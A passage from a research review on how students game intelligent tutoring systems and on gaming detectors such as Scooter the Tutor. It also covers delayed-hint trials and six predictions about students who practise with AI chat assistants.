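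Another explanation is that the Help Tutor could check how students obtained help but not what they did with it. It could measure whether a student left a hint open long enough to read it, but not whether she connected it to the problem. The second hint in the isosceles example is 14 words long, and most teenagers could read it in well under eight seconds. If the real hints were about as short, the comparison group already had time to read them, and the extra four seconds would help only if students spent them thinking.

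This explanation best fits the results of other experiments. Roll and colleagues point out that students often did learn more when researchers changed the content of the help or made students reflect on it. In a 2002 experiment by Schworm and Renkl, for example, students learned more from questions that prompted deep reflection than from ordinary hints. The version of the geometry tutor described in the first section, which made students name the theorem behind each step, also improved their understanding, although it didn't teach them when to ask for help.

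Koedinger and colleagues report that when a version of the tutor asked students to explain steps in their own words but gave no feedback, students largely ignored the request and wrote very few good explanations. When the tutor responded to what they wrote, students learned to explain better and did no worse at solving problems, even though explaining left less time for practice.

### When the answer itself teaches

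The help-seeking model classifies clicking quickly through to the bottom-out hint as an error, but Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argued in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* that it can be a sensible choice. A worked example is a problem shown with its solution for the student to study. Earlier research had found that students learn well from a mix of studying worked examples and solving problems, especially if they explain the examples to themselves. The tutor had no button for requesting an example, so a student who wanted one had to click through the hints.

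On this view, what matters is how long she thinks about the answer once she has it. Shih and colleagues estimated that time from the logs in two parts. The first is the time between opening the bottom-out hint and entering the answer, minus the time she needs to type. The second is the time she spends thinking back over the hint after entering the answer. The log includes this time in the next step, so the researchers took her time on that step and subtracted her usual time on a step when she has done the previous one without the bottom-out hint.

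Take the hint abuser from the first section, who opened the bottom-out hint after 5 seconds and entered 70 after 12. If she needs 1 second to type an answer, she thought for 6 seconds beforehand. Suppose her next step takes 20 seconds and such steps usually take her 16. She then gets another 4 seconds for reflection, which makes 10 seconds in all. One such figure means little, because she may have been looking out of the window. The researchers therefore used each student's median over many hints, which keeps a few long distractions from affecting the result. (The longest single action in the logs lasted more than 25 minutes.)

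They applied the method to old logs from the experiment in which some students had to name theorems. Among the 18 students who used the standard tutor, those who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints learned more (a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain). Among the 19 who had to name theorems, the correlation was 0.41. Total time on the tutor correlated less with learning gain in the standard group (0.23). Time spent thinking about bottom-out hints barely correlated with pre-test scores, so the pattern does not simply reflect stronger students taking more care.

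With so few students, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.77, and the second correlation is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the link goes the other way. Shih and colleagues concluded that time spent thinking about bottom-out hints benefits all students, but no one assigned students to think longer, and a motivated student might both think longer and learn more for other reasons. The same problem arose with the Help Tutor, which changed a behaviour that predicted learning but did not improve learning.

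Their results give good reason not to count every use of the bottom-out hint as abuse. If a program's warnings depend only on clicks, a student who copies the answer of 70 will get the same warning as one who works out why it is right.

### Asking after a mistake

Logs cannot record what students are thinking, so another team asked students to think aloud. For *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014) paid ten undergraduates to solve work and energy problems for two hours with the physics tutor Andes. The students had already taken a midterm on the topic but had never used Andes. The researchers recorded the students' screens and voices, and studied each episode from when an entry turned red until the student corrected or deleted it.

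After seeing that an entry was wrong, students who asked for a hint tended to learn something new or remember something they had known, while those who kept trying without asking tended to learn nothing and leave the mistake uncorrected. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that avoiding help hurts learning, and it supports the rule that a student who can't see her mistake should ask for a hint.

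One student entered a distance, d = 2.50 m, and Andes marked it wrong because he had not yet defined d. He tried to define it with the wrong tool, deleted the attempt and asked for a hint. He learned from the hint that a quantity with a direction needs the vector tool. After using that tool, he re-entered the distance and Andes marked it correct. Another student was stuck until he opened the list of principles in the help menu and found an equation linking speed, acceleration and distance. His surprise on the recording suggested he had never seen it before.

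The first of these episodes also shows the study's main limit. Much of what students learned was how to use Andes, such as which tool to use for which quantity, which they couldn't work out from physics. A hint is bound to beat repeated guessing there, but it may have less of an advantage when the student could find the mistake herself. The study also had only ten students, one person classified the episodes without a second coder, and students may have asked for help on the mistakes that were easiest to fix.

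Ranganathan and colleagues were less hopeful than Shih's team about the bottom-out hint. In their review of earlier work, they wrote that some students explain the hint to themselves but most simply copy it. The two views are compatible, because Shih's correlations don't measure how many students stop to think about the hint.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 Koedinger and Aleven called the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. A human or software tutor has to decide how much information to give a student so that she learns the most. If the tutor explains, the student gets correct information quickly and avoids a long struggle, but she may take it in passively or stop trying. If the tutor withholds information, she has to recall or work out the idea herself, which can help her remember it, but she may also waste time, get discouraged or practise a mistake.

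It is a dilemma because giving help and withholding it both have drawbacks, and the right balance varies. If our geometry student has never met the rule about equal angles, showing her the answer, 70, may be a good use of a minute because she can work backwards from it, but if she half knows the rule, the same answer deprives her of the practice she needs. Advice to give just enough help is of little use to a designer unless someone can say how much is enough for a particular student on a particular step.

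Cognitive Tutors dealt with the dilemma mainly by letting the student decide, and in the geometry tutor many students decided badly. A program can decide for the student instead, but it has to rely on a rough estimate of her skill and on the timing of her clicks. Shih's results suggest that fast clicks can be misleading.

Aleven, Roll, McLaren and Koedinger reviewed this research in their 2016 paper, *Help Helps, But Only So Much*. They concluded that hints can improve learning and that students can learn to use them better, but the Help Tutor experiments found no sign that students who used hints better learned more geometry. The project's most ambitious aim was for students who had learned to seek help well to learn later topics faster, but technical problems prevented the researchers from measuring this in either experiment.

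## Detecting and discouraging gaming: Scooter the Tutor and its successors

The Help Tutor commented on every kind of poor help-seeking and let students ignore its advice. Other researchers focused on gaming. Some built detectors so the software could respond when a student gamed, while others made gaming harder for everyone by delaying hints or taking them away.

### How researchers build a detector

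*Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for building a gaming detector. Two or more people label short stretches of student activity as gaming or not. They either watch students in class for 20 seconds at a time or read text replays, which are log extracts of about five consecutive actions. If the labellers agree well enough, the researchers treat the labels as correct. They then look for features of the logs that predict the labels, fit a model to those features and test it on data not used for fitting.

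Baker and his colleagues published a gaming detector in 2004, trained on classroom observations of students using the scatterplot lesson. It used 24 features of each action, such as whether the student used a menu or a text box, how long she took and how many errors she had made on the same skill in past problems. Detectors of this kind can also use the tutor's estimate of the student's skill. The detector predicted whether each action was gaming, then combined the predictions to estimate how much time each student spent gaming, which the researchers could compare with the observers' records.

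A revised version of the detector added two more features and focused on harmful gaming, the kind associated with poor learning. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues tested it on new students and on a second lesson, about the surface area of solids. They measured accuracy with A′, the probability that the detector can tell a gaming student from a non-gaming student when given one of each. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

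| Lesson and students used for training | Lesson and students used for testing | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplots, 2003 | Same lesson and students | 0.85 |
| Scatterplots, 2003 | Scatterplots, 2004 | 0.76 |
| Scatterplots, 2004 | Same lesson and students | 0.92 |
| Scatterplots, 2004 | Scatterplots, 2003 | 0.77 |
| Scatterplots, 2004 | Surface area, 2004 | 0.55 |
| Surface area, 2004 | Same lesson and students | 0.80 |
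| Surface area, 2004 | Scatterplots, 2004 | 0.53 |

The detector worked fairly well on new students, even though the 2004 group gamed 88% more often than the 2003 group and the observers had seen students teach each other new ways to game. It did little better than chance on a new lesson. Gaming looked different in the logs of the two lessons, although the observers had noticed no real difference. In the scatterplot lesson, gamers made many errors on pop-up menus, while in the surface-area lesson they asked for help several times in a row on skills they usually got wrong.

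The team found that training on more lessons improved results on unfamiliar lessons by more than the extra data alone would explain, and Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) reported a detector that transferred successfully to both new students and new lessons. Detectors can also become less accurate over time because companies keep changing their software. Levin, Baker and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* by running detectors trained on old data on logs from 16 years later. A simple decision tree, which sorts actions by a series of yes-or-no questions, held up well, but newer and more complex algorithms did not.

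### Rules written by hand

Researchers can also write a detector's rules themselves. One widely used detector consists of 13 patterns, which its makers wrote after studying how experts decide whether a student is gaming. In one pattern, quoted by Huang and colleagues (2022), a student enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer in the same place, then another similar answer. Two answers count as similar if they differ by at most two changed, added or deleted characters.

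The four invented logs from the first section show how such a rule can go wrong. The systematic guesser entered 40, 50, 60 and 70, which fits the pattern. The student who avoided help entered 140, 40, 100 and 140, which also fits, although she waited at least 45 seconds between entries and was stuck, not rushing. None of the 13 patterns detects the hint abuser, because each includes at least one wrong entry and she made none. She clicked through four hints in four seconds and copied the right answer.

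In the algebra tutor that Huang and colleagues studied, this detector flagged 18% of actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in two earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. The rate depended heavily on the type of question. Based on their fitted model, the detector would flag about 27% of a typical student's actions on drop-down menus, 11% in text boxes and 3% in tables.

Huang and colleagues' alternative borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to give more credit for a right answer to a hard question. Their model predicts each flag from the type of question and the student's pre-test score and amount of practice. They treat whatever these factors don't explain as the student's own tendency to game. They judged the method by whether students with a stronger tendency learned less, so they published no hit rate or false-alarm rate for it. The table shows the correlation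 between this tendency and learning gains.

| Experiment | Students | Original detector | Item-response version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | 129 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Spring 2020 | 222 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Autumn 2021 | 99 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The new correlations are still modest, but the correction changed the experiments' apparent results. With the original detector, a redesigned version of the tutor appeared to increase gaming in 2019 and reduce it in 2020. With the item-response version, there was no clear difference in either year. The redesign had changed how many drop-down menus students saw, and the original detector misclassified this as a change in their behaviour.

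### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose students are gaming in 3% of 1,000 clips of their activity, about the rate observers recorded in 2004, and a detector catches 70% of the gaming and wrongly flags 5% of the other clips. It would correctly flag 21 clips and wrongly flag about 49.

| | Clips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 30 | 21 |
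| Not gaming | 970 | about 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 70 |

Only 21 of the 70 alarms (30%) are correct. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to the clips without gaming, which far outnumber the clips with it. If students gamed in 18% of clips, the same detector would raise 126 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so about three-quarters would be correct.

A designer therefore has to consider how the response affects students who were not gaming. In the 3% case, false alarms outnumber correct ones by 2.3 to 1, so a response does more harm than good unless it helps a gamer more than 2.3 times as much as it harms someone else. Locking the hints would probably fail this test because many of the wrongly flagged students may need them. A short message or an extra exercise does much less harm if the alarm is false. Huang and colleagues warn that interrupting a student who is working productively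 may impair her learning and make her trust the system less, leading her to disengage.

The designer can also wait for several alarms from the same student before acting. This reduces false accusations but misses students who game only briefly.

### Scooter the Tutor

In 2006 Baker and his colleagues tested Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog that appeared on the screen of a Cognitive Tutor. Scooter looked happy while the student worked normally and angrier the more she gamed. The program also gave her extra exercises on the steps she had bypassed. If Scooter had been part of the geometry tutor in our example, a student who guessed her way to 70 might have had to answer another question about equal angles.

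Belmontes, Fontaine and Genato (2011) explain in *Gaming in Middle Schools* that the exercises gave students a second chance to learn the material and made gaming a poor way to finish early. The designers wanted to affect students who weren't gaming as little as possible. A student flagged by mistake would get some unnecessary practice and see the cartoon dog look angry, but she could still use the hints.

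*The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Scooter reduced gaming and that students who had it did better on a post-test than a control group. This is a better result than the Help Tutor achieved, and Scooter's extra exercises may explain why. The Help Tutor told students to use hints more carefully but gave them no extra practice on what they had missed. Because Scooter both discouraged gaming and gave gamers more practice, the result does not show that less gaming raised their scores.

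Belmontes and colleagues, three undergraduates whom Baker supervised, repeated the experiment at a Massachusetts middle school that had never used tutoring software of this kind. They randomly assigned 139 students to use the scatterplot tutor with or without Scooter for 80 minutes over two days.

| Group | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Scooter | 68% | 76% | 8 points |
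| With Scooter | 60% | 77% | 17 points |

The Scooter group's gain was twice as large, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The group had also started 8 points behind and finished only 1 point ahead. A group that scores low on a first test partly by chance tends to improve on the second anyway, so the post-test scores are probably the fairer comparison.

The researchers also divided students by how often Scooter had intervened. Students with no more than one intervention gained the most. Those with six to twelve gained more than those with two to four, as we would expect if the exercises helped the heaviest gamers catch up. But the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.09), and the students' own behaviour determined their group. The researchers did not compare how much students gamed with and without Scooter, so we can't confirm from this study that it reduced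 gaming.

The study took a week, which gave students little time to learn how to avoid detection. When Baker and colleagues tested their detector on new lessons, they had warned that it would soon stop working if the tutor gave students an incentive to learn how to fool it. They wrote that the tutor's response therefore has to give students a reason to use the software properly. LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop* adds that systems that detect gaming and respond to it have typically taken a lot of time to build and have been hard to scale.

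### Delayed hints and unrequested help

A tutor can impose a delay between hints without a gaming detector. Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, tested a delay in a tutor that also gave proactive (unrequested) help. They told some students to request hints only when they really needed them and made these students wait 10 seconds for a hint.

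If each hint took 10 seconds to appear, the hint abuser in the first section would need 40 seconds instead of four to reach the bottom-out hint. The sensible student would hardly notice, because she spent at least 15 seconds thinking before each request.

When Murray and VanLehn discouraged students from asking for help, those students asked much less often but overall did no better than the others. Across the whole sample, students who asked for less help scored higher on the post-test. If asking less had caused the higher scores, the discouraged group should have scored higher too. More likely, stronger students needed fewer hints, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from asking less. Among students with low pre-test scores, the discouraged ones gained somewhat more, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

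Murray and VanLehn reported a new type of help abuse, and LearnLab cites their study as evidence that delays lead some students to find new ways to game. Students can also game proactive help by entering wrong answers until the tutor steps in, and the automatic hints in the Algebra Cognitive Tutor have the same weakness. But proactive help also reaches students who would never ask, and in 2006 Murray and VanLehn found that it was more effective for some students and could save time. Removing it to stop gaming makes help avoidance more harmful.

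### Displays of behaviour and progress

In 2006 Walonoski and Heffernan added a graph of each student's actions to ASSISTments, visible to both the student and her teacher, and gaming fell. Vanacore and colleagues say students may have reflected on their behaviour or simply felt watched. The second explanation would fit what Baker saw in classrooms when teachers walked away, because the display lets a teacher watch everyone at once.

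Another team later found that a different visual display also reduced gaming, but neither study measured learning. In 2008, Baker and colleagues described the early trials as lasting only about a week, so the effect may have worn off as the display became familiar. Vanacore and colleagues also suspect that students would game the display itself. A student could, for example, wait a few seconds between clicks to make her graph look better without reading any more of the hints.

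Arroyo and colleagues tried progress charts in 2007. LearnLab names their system and Scooter as the two that reduced gaming and also improved learning. Vanacore and colleagues credit only Scooter with a significant effect on learning, but their review does not discuss the progress charts. Unlike a delay, a chart gives students something to work towards, and if everyone sees it, wrongly detecting gaming does no harm. How well a chart works depends on what it measures, because students can raise a count of completed problems by gaming.

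### Withholding help until the end

Vanacore and colleagues used a randomized trial of 779 students at nine schools to examine a stronger measure. The students worked on the same 218 algebra problems in ASSISTments over nine half-hour sessions. In one version, they could request three hints on each problem, the last of which gave the solution, and try as many answers as they liked. In the other, they could enter only one answer per problem, and they could see which answers were right and ask for hints only after finishing the whole problem set.

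The delayed version makes both hint abuse and repeated guessing impossible during the problem set. To find out whether it helps gamers in particular, the researchers needed to compare gamers in one group with similar students in the other, but nobody in the delayed group had the chance to game. They dealt with this in three steps:

1. They ran the 13-pattern detector on the logs of students with immediate help, and used those students' earlier test scores, attitudes and other characteristics to model each one's tendency to game.
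2. They used the model to estimate how much each student in the delayed group would have gamed if she had been given immediate help.
3. They compared the post-test scores of students with similar tendencies in the two groups.

The estimated effect of immediate help was 0.06 SD for students with an average gaming-tendency score of 0, and it fell by 0.11 SD for each additional point on that scale.

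| Students by tendency to game | Average *g* | Effect of immediate help |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −1.05 | +0.18 SD |
| Second quarter | −0.23 | +0.09 SD |
| Third quarter | 0.28 | +0.03 SD |
| Highest quarter | 0.76 | −0.02 SD |

Immediate help benefited students who rarely gamed but made almost no difference to the heaviest gamers. The estimates are uncertain, with a 93% probability that the benefit shrinks as gaming increases. Vanacore and colleagues conclude that students prone to gaming may benefit from delayed help, but for the quarter of students who gamed most, the estimated benefit is only 0.02 SD, which is too small to matter much.

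The delayed version removed the opportunity to game, but this closed less than a quarter of the post-test gap associated with gaming. Each extra point on the gaming scale went with post-test scores 0.37 SD lower in the delayed version, compared with 0.48 SD lower in the immediate version. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps a habit of rushing, since students who had hurried through the pre-tests also gamed more. This is further evidence that poor learning and gaming partly share a cause.

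The researchers suggest turning off immediate help only for students whom a detector identifies as gaming, although they note that this could frustrate them. By their estimates, a student in the highest quarter would gain 0.02 SD from losing immediate help, while a student in the lowest quarter would lose 0.18 SD. If the students wrongly identified were in the lowest quarter, more than nine in ten of the detector's decisions to turn off help would have to be right for the policy to do more good than harm.

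The study also illustrates how false alarms build up. The detector flagged 4.6% of clips but 94% of students at least once. Each student produced about 230 clips, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clips at random would flag about 90% of students at least once, even if none of them had gamed.

### Two algebra games

A second 2024 analysis of the same trial added two groups who used algebra games, for a total of 1,976 students. In *From Here to There!*, players drag numbers and symbols to turn one expression into another. In *DragonBox*, they free a dragon from a box by isolating it on one side of an equation, at first with pictures instead of numbers. Both games are designed to make difficult problems more enjoyable, which might reduce the frustration associated with gaming the system.

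Compared with immediate help in ASSISTments, *DragonBox* raised post-test scores by about 0.08 SD, and there was little sign that the effect depended on how prone a student was to gaming. *From Here to There!* made almost no difference to the average student (0.01 SD) and probably worked less well for students prone to gaming. The researchers suggest that its goals were more abstract, which fits the earlier finding that students game more when a lesson is abstract or unclear.

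The Decimal Point experiment found that an educational game raised learning by reducing gaming the system, but these results suggest that adding game elements is not enough. They can't show whether either game reduced gaming the system, because the researchers ran the detector only on students with immediate help.

This larger analysis again found that delayed help was worse for most students. The average student lost about 0.10 SD, and only students with a gaming score above 1, about 5% of the total, benefited. Withholding help from a whole class to stop gaming therefore seems likely to harm most students more than it helps the few.

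### What gaming does to estimates of skill

Gaming can also distort the software's estimates of what students know. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested how much. The study added simulated gaming to 5%, 25% or 50% of the data in logs from ASSISTments and a Cognitive Tutor, then trained three kinds of skill model on the result: the Bayesian knowledge tracing described in the first section, a regression model and a neural network.

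They then used AUC to measure how well each model predicted students' answers in logs without the simulated gaming. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of success to a right answer than to a wrong one.

| Simulated behaviour | How the researchers produced it | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing and careless clicking | Changed right answers to wrong ones and set response times to one second | −15.2% |
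| Hint abuse | Added three to five rapid hint requests, often followed by a right answer | −1.8% |
| Systematic guessing | Added quick wrong answers followed by a right one | about 0 |

If a model started with an AUC of 0.75, a 15.2% drop would bring it down to about 0.64. The largest single drop was 28%, in the regression model when half the data contained random errors. Hint abuse and systematic guessing had little effect, and they are closer to what most gamers do, since most gamers are trying to get answers accepted. Gaming is also usually much rarer in real classrooms than 25% or 50%. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about careless answers than about gaming in the usual sense.

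A model that predicts answers well across a group of students can still be wrong about a particular gamer. Liu and colleagues warn that students who abuse hints may appear to have mastered a skill and then get problems that are too hard. Whether that happens depends on which actions the model counts. Standard knowledge tracing would lower its estimate of the hint abuser's skill in the geometry example because she opened with a hint, so it may give her practice she does not need if she already knew the rule. A model that counted only her final answer would raise its estimate and may move her on before she has learned the rule.

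Researchers have tried to correct for this by estimating knowledge and gaming together. *Knowledge or Gaming?* describes a model that uses a student's repeated attempts at a question to estimate how much of her success comes from gaming, then estimates the same for questions she answers only once. It modelled learning more effectively on two sets of real student data. Correcting estimates this way doesn't involve accusing students or withholding help, so a mistake about one student does less harm than locking her hint button would.

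## Six predictions for AI assistants

The older research supports six predictions about students who practise with a chat assistant. Several depend on how much time a student can save by not doing the work. The times in this table are invented.

| What the student does on one step | Time |
|---|---|
| Works it out | 90 seconds |
| Clicks through a four-hint ladder to the answer | 4 seconds |
| Does the same with a 10-second delay before each hint | 44 seconds |
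| Asks a chatbot for the answer | 15 seconds |
| Enters one guess | 5 seconds |

The times for hints leave out reading.

Even with the delay, going through the hint ladder takes about half as long as doing the work. If a chatbot is open in another tab, the delay mainly gives the student a reason to switch to it. Whether guessing saves time depends on the question. On a four-option menu that allows repeated tries, the student needs 2.5 guesses on average, or 12.5 seconds, which is faster than using the chatbot. If the answer is an angle that could be any whole number of degrees, guessing will rarely be worth it.

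Suppose the program has a mastery rule of three correct answers in a row, with a new four-option question after every attempt. A student who guesses blindly needs 4 attempts on average to get one right. To get two in a row, she must get one right and then guess correctly again, and a miss sends her back to the start, so she needs an average of (4 + 1) × 4 = 20 attempts. For three in a row she needs (20 + 1) × 4 = 84, which takes 7 minutes. Working out three questions takes 4.5 minutes if she gets them all right.

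Honest work is therefore faster on average than blind guessing, but about 47% of blind guessers would still finish within 4.5 minutes by luck. A student who can rule out one option on each question needs 39 attempts on average (3 minutes 15 seconds), and one who can rule out two needs 14 (70 seconds). Getting three answers from a chatbot takes 45 seconds, so a mastery rule does little to prevent copying, though it can discourage blind guessing.

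### 1. Some students will extract answers, mostly on what they know least

Observers and detectors have found gaming in many tutoring programs, which strongly supports the first half of this prediction. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Harmful gaming tended to occur on the hardest steps, but researchers had used test scores to train the detector that found this, and students using the algebra tutor gamed most where guessing was easy. The students who game may also vary between lessons. When Baker and colleagues compared two lessons, how often a student gamed in one correlated only weakly (0.22) with how often she gamed in the other.

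Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Without Doing*, gave 14 programming students three tasks and let them use any resource. Nine used a language model on the familiar task, which was to find the largest of a series of numbers, and 12 used one on each of the other two. This fits the prediction, but the difference is only three students, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

A better test would compare each student's requests with her pre-test results. The prediction is wrong if students ask for complete answers as often on topics they know well as on topics they don't, or if hardly anyone asks for them.

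### 2. Practice scores will rise while unaided scores fall

Practice scores should rise whenever an assistant gives correct answers and students copy them. A fall in unaided scores is less certain, because poor motivation or weak prior knowledge could explain the correlation between gaming and low test scores. In the trial that Vanacore and colleagues analysed, students who could open a hint containing the solution at any time learned slightly more on average than students who had to wait.

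The older evidence therefore predicts a fall for students who copy most of their answers from a chatbot. The class average will fall only if such copying is much more common than gaming a tutor was. That is plausible, since one message can get a complete answer to almost any question.

*Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students who used commercial language models on assignment problems did better on them but worse in the course. Those students chose to use the models, so they may already have been struggling. A randomized trial would refute the prediction if students with an answer-giving assistant did at least as well on an unaided test as students without one.

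### 3. Withholding answers will move many students to guessing, skipping or leaving

Murray and VanLehn made students wait 10 seconds for hints and saw a new type of help abuse. That one small experiment doesn't show how many students would react this way to a chat assistant, so the word "many" in the prediction goes beyond the evidence. Students in the older studies also had less opportunity to leave, since they usually sat in a lesson with one program. The evidence for leaving comes from early chat tools. Xiao and colleagues report that students tend to underuse assistants that withhold solutions and to prefer ChatGPT.

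To test the prediction, researchers have to classify what students do after a guiding question. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, use a language model to calculate a "scaffolding resistance score":

(demands for the answer + 0.5 × guidance ignored) ÷ all hints and guiding questions offered.

If a student gets ten guiding questions, demands the answer after four and ignores two, her score is 0.5. The model's scores correlated at 0.67 with human raters' scores. But a student who closes the window sends no reply to classify, so researchers also need to count the sessions that end after a guiding question.

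The prediction is wrong if most students make a real attempt when the assistant withholds answers, and keep using it as much as students whose assistant gives answers.

### 4. Many who need help will not ask

Students using the geometry tutor often avoided help they needed. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) reports a more recent experiment with a logic tutor, in which students avoided help on an estimated 26.6% of training steps, compared with 12.5% among students who also received unrequested hints. Part of that difference arises because the researchers counted an unrequested hint as appropriate help wherever their model predicted a need for it. Still, several programs have shown the same problem, so the prediction that students will avoid help they need from AI assistants is one of the better-supported ones.

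Chat assistants reduce one obstacle to asking for help, the fear of being judged. Hak and colleagues cite research in which students felt more comfortable putting basic questions to ChatGPT than to a human tutor, largely for this reason. But a chatbot usually waits for the student to write first. Some students also limit their use on purpose. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which students who worried that over-reliance would harm their programming skills reported using language models less.

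Researchers can't test this prediction with chat logs alone, because students who never write to the assistant don't appear in them. If researchers also had records of students' exercises, they could refute the prediction by showing that nearly all students who make repeated errors soon ask for help.

### 5. Help will teach more when it follows an attempt and progress requires understanding

This prediction combines several findings. Physics students who asked for a hint after seeing a mistake tended to learn from it, Scooter's extra exercises may have helped gamers catch up, and students who had to name theorems understood more geometry. Each finding has moderate support at best, and these experiments did not test the two conditions together. Help should also come soon after the attempt, because students who had to wait until the end of a problem set learned less on average.

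It is difficult to make sure students understand an answer before they move on. ASSISTments required students with immediate help to enter the right answer first, but these students could copy it from the last hint. Asking a new question without help is a better check, and so is asking the student to explain the step, as long as the student can't get a chatbot to write the explanation.

A trial could vary the two conditions separately. If students who got help before trying, or who could move on with a copied answer, did as well as the others on an unaided test, that would count against the prediction.

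### 6. An answer that is studied can teach

The main evidence comes from Shih and colleagues, who found that students who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints learned more. They also examined how this time changed for 15 students who had to give reasons by naming theorems. Those whose thinking time increased learned more (a correlation of 0.38), but the average change was not statistically different from zero, so asking for reasons did not reliably make students study the hints for longer. This is the weakest evidence for any of the six predictions, because the sample was small and thinking time was not randomly assigned.

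Chatbots may have an advantage here because they usually explain their answers. Vanacore and colleagues cite a study in which students did better with an explanation than with the answer alone.

But studying an answer may not be enough. Hak and colleagues saw students read complete programs attentively and work backwards from them without learning to plan or solve problems on their own, a pattern they call "pseudo-apprenticeship". One student asked for help getting started, received a complete solution and spent nine minutes working with it. There was no unaided test afterwards, so we don't know whether the student learned anything from it.

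The prediction is wrong if students who have to study and explain complete answers learn no more than students who copy them. It can still be right if unaided scores fall across the class, because most students may copy without studying.

### Where the comparison could fail

Free text makes it harder to recognise when students are trying to extract answers, because a polite question to a chatbot may produce a complete solution that the student did not want. Free text could also make help more useful than the older tutoring-system results suggest.

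Access to a second chatbot weakens any test of withholding answers. If students in both groups of a trial use ChatGPT at home, the trial compares two assistants that neither group relies on, and a finding of no difference would be weak evidence about the effect of withholding answers. The restricted assistant may also fail to withhold them. Kobler and colleagues cite research in which language models told to ask Socratic questions often gave away the solution.

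Language models also make mistakes. If an assistant is often wrong, copying its answers might not raise practice scores. Its errors could help students who learn to check the answers, but they would mislead students who trust the assistant. This difference from tutoring software matters less as models improve.

The last difference is what users want. Most of the classroom evidence comes from teenagers practising skills for a later test. An adult who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may want only a working spreadsheet. It is then sensible for her to ask for executive help, and a low score on an unaided test matters only if she will need the skill later.

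### Help-seeking with a language model

Xiao and colleagues adapt Nelson-Le Gall's 1981 model, which divides help-seeking into five stages, and describe what can go wrong at each stage when the help comes from a language model.

| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noticing the need for help | The chatbot waits, so the student has to recognise that she is stuck |
| Deciding to ask | She asks too often, or avoids asking because she fears becoming dependent |
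| Choosing a helper | She treats the model as a source of solutions instead of a tutor |
| Asking | She can't describe the problem or leaves out essential context |
| Using the reply | She trusts a wrong answer or doesn't know how to check it |

Students using a hint button didn't have to choose a helper or write a request, because the button offered one source of help and already had the context of the step. With a chatbot, a student can know that she needs help, ask for it and still get a useless response. *HelpCoach* (2026) addresses this with "targeted help-seeking", in which a student specifies the knowledge she needs and the form of support she wants. Our geometry student might write, "Which rule connects equal sides with equal angles? Give me a hint, not the answer."

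Xiao and colleagues taught a similar skill to 22 programming novices, who got better at writing prompts that make a model act as a tutor. Valle Torre and colleagues discussed instrumental and executive requests with their Dutch programming class, then held short individual sessions. Afterwards the share of executive requests fell, but the rise in average exam marks, from 7.28 to 7.56, was not statistically significant. The Help Tutor also improved students' requests without a clear gain in the subject itself.

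Some figures from tutoring research are misinterpreted in work on AI assistants. Kobler and colleagues, for example, cite two figures as rates of gaming when neither is one. The first is the 72% figure for unproductive actions in the geometry tutor, and the second is the 94% of students whom the detector flagged at least once in the trial that Vanacore's team analysed. Expecting gaming on that scale from chatbot users would overstate what the older research predicts.

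### What was in print before the trials

As early as 2023, *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* noted worries about over-reliance and cited a laboratory study in which students submitted AI-generated code unchanged about half the time. Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024) watched 15 beginners use ChatGPT, and about a third asked for a complete solution before making any effort of their own.

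The table separates what researchers had published by the end of 2024 from what owes more to hindsight.

| Prediction | In print by 2024 | Mostly hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Students extract answers | Observed with both tutors and chatbots | That chatbot users do it most where they know least |
| Practice scores rise, unaided scores fall | Gaming and heavy chatbot use both linked to poorer results | A fall in the average for a whole class |
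| Withholding diverts students | New help abuse after delays; students preferring ChatGPT | That many students will react this way |
| Many don't ask | Observed with both tutors and chatbots | Little |
| Help works best after an attempt, with a check on understanding | Advice to try first and then ask a chatbot | The combination of the two conditions |
| A studied answer can teach | Evidence from bottom-out hints; chat tools that offer worked examples | Little |

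These six predictions were chosen with hindsight, in late 2026, after trial results had come out. The older literature is large enough to support other predictions. In 2023, someone who had read mainly about the Help Tutor could reasonably have predicted that changing how students ask for help would make no difference to their test scores.

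## An assistant that gives answers: the GPT-4 trial in a Turkish high school

In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics with a chatbot, a restricted version of it, or only their books and notes, and then took an exam alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports this randomized trial, which tested how help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, affects learning. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

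About fifty classes in grades 9, 10 and 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. Every session had three parts:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved one or more examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems, with help that depended on their group.
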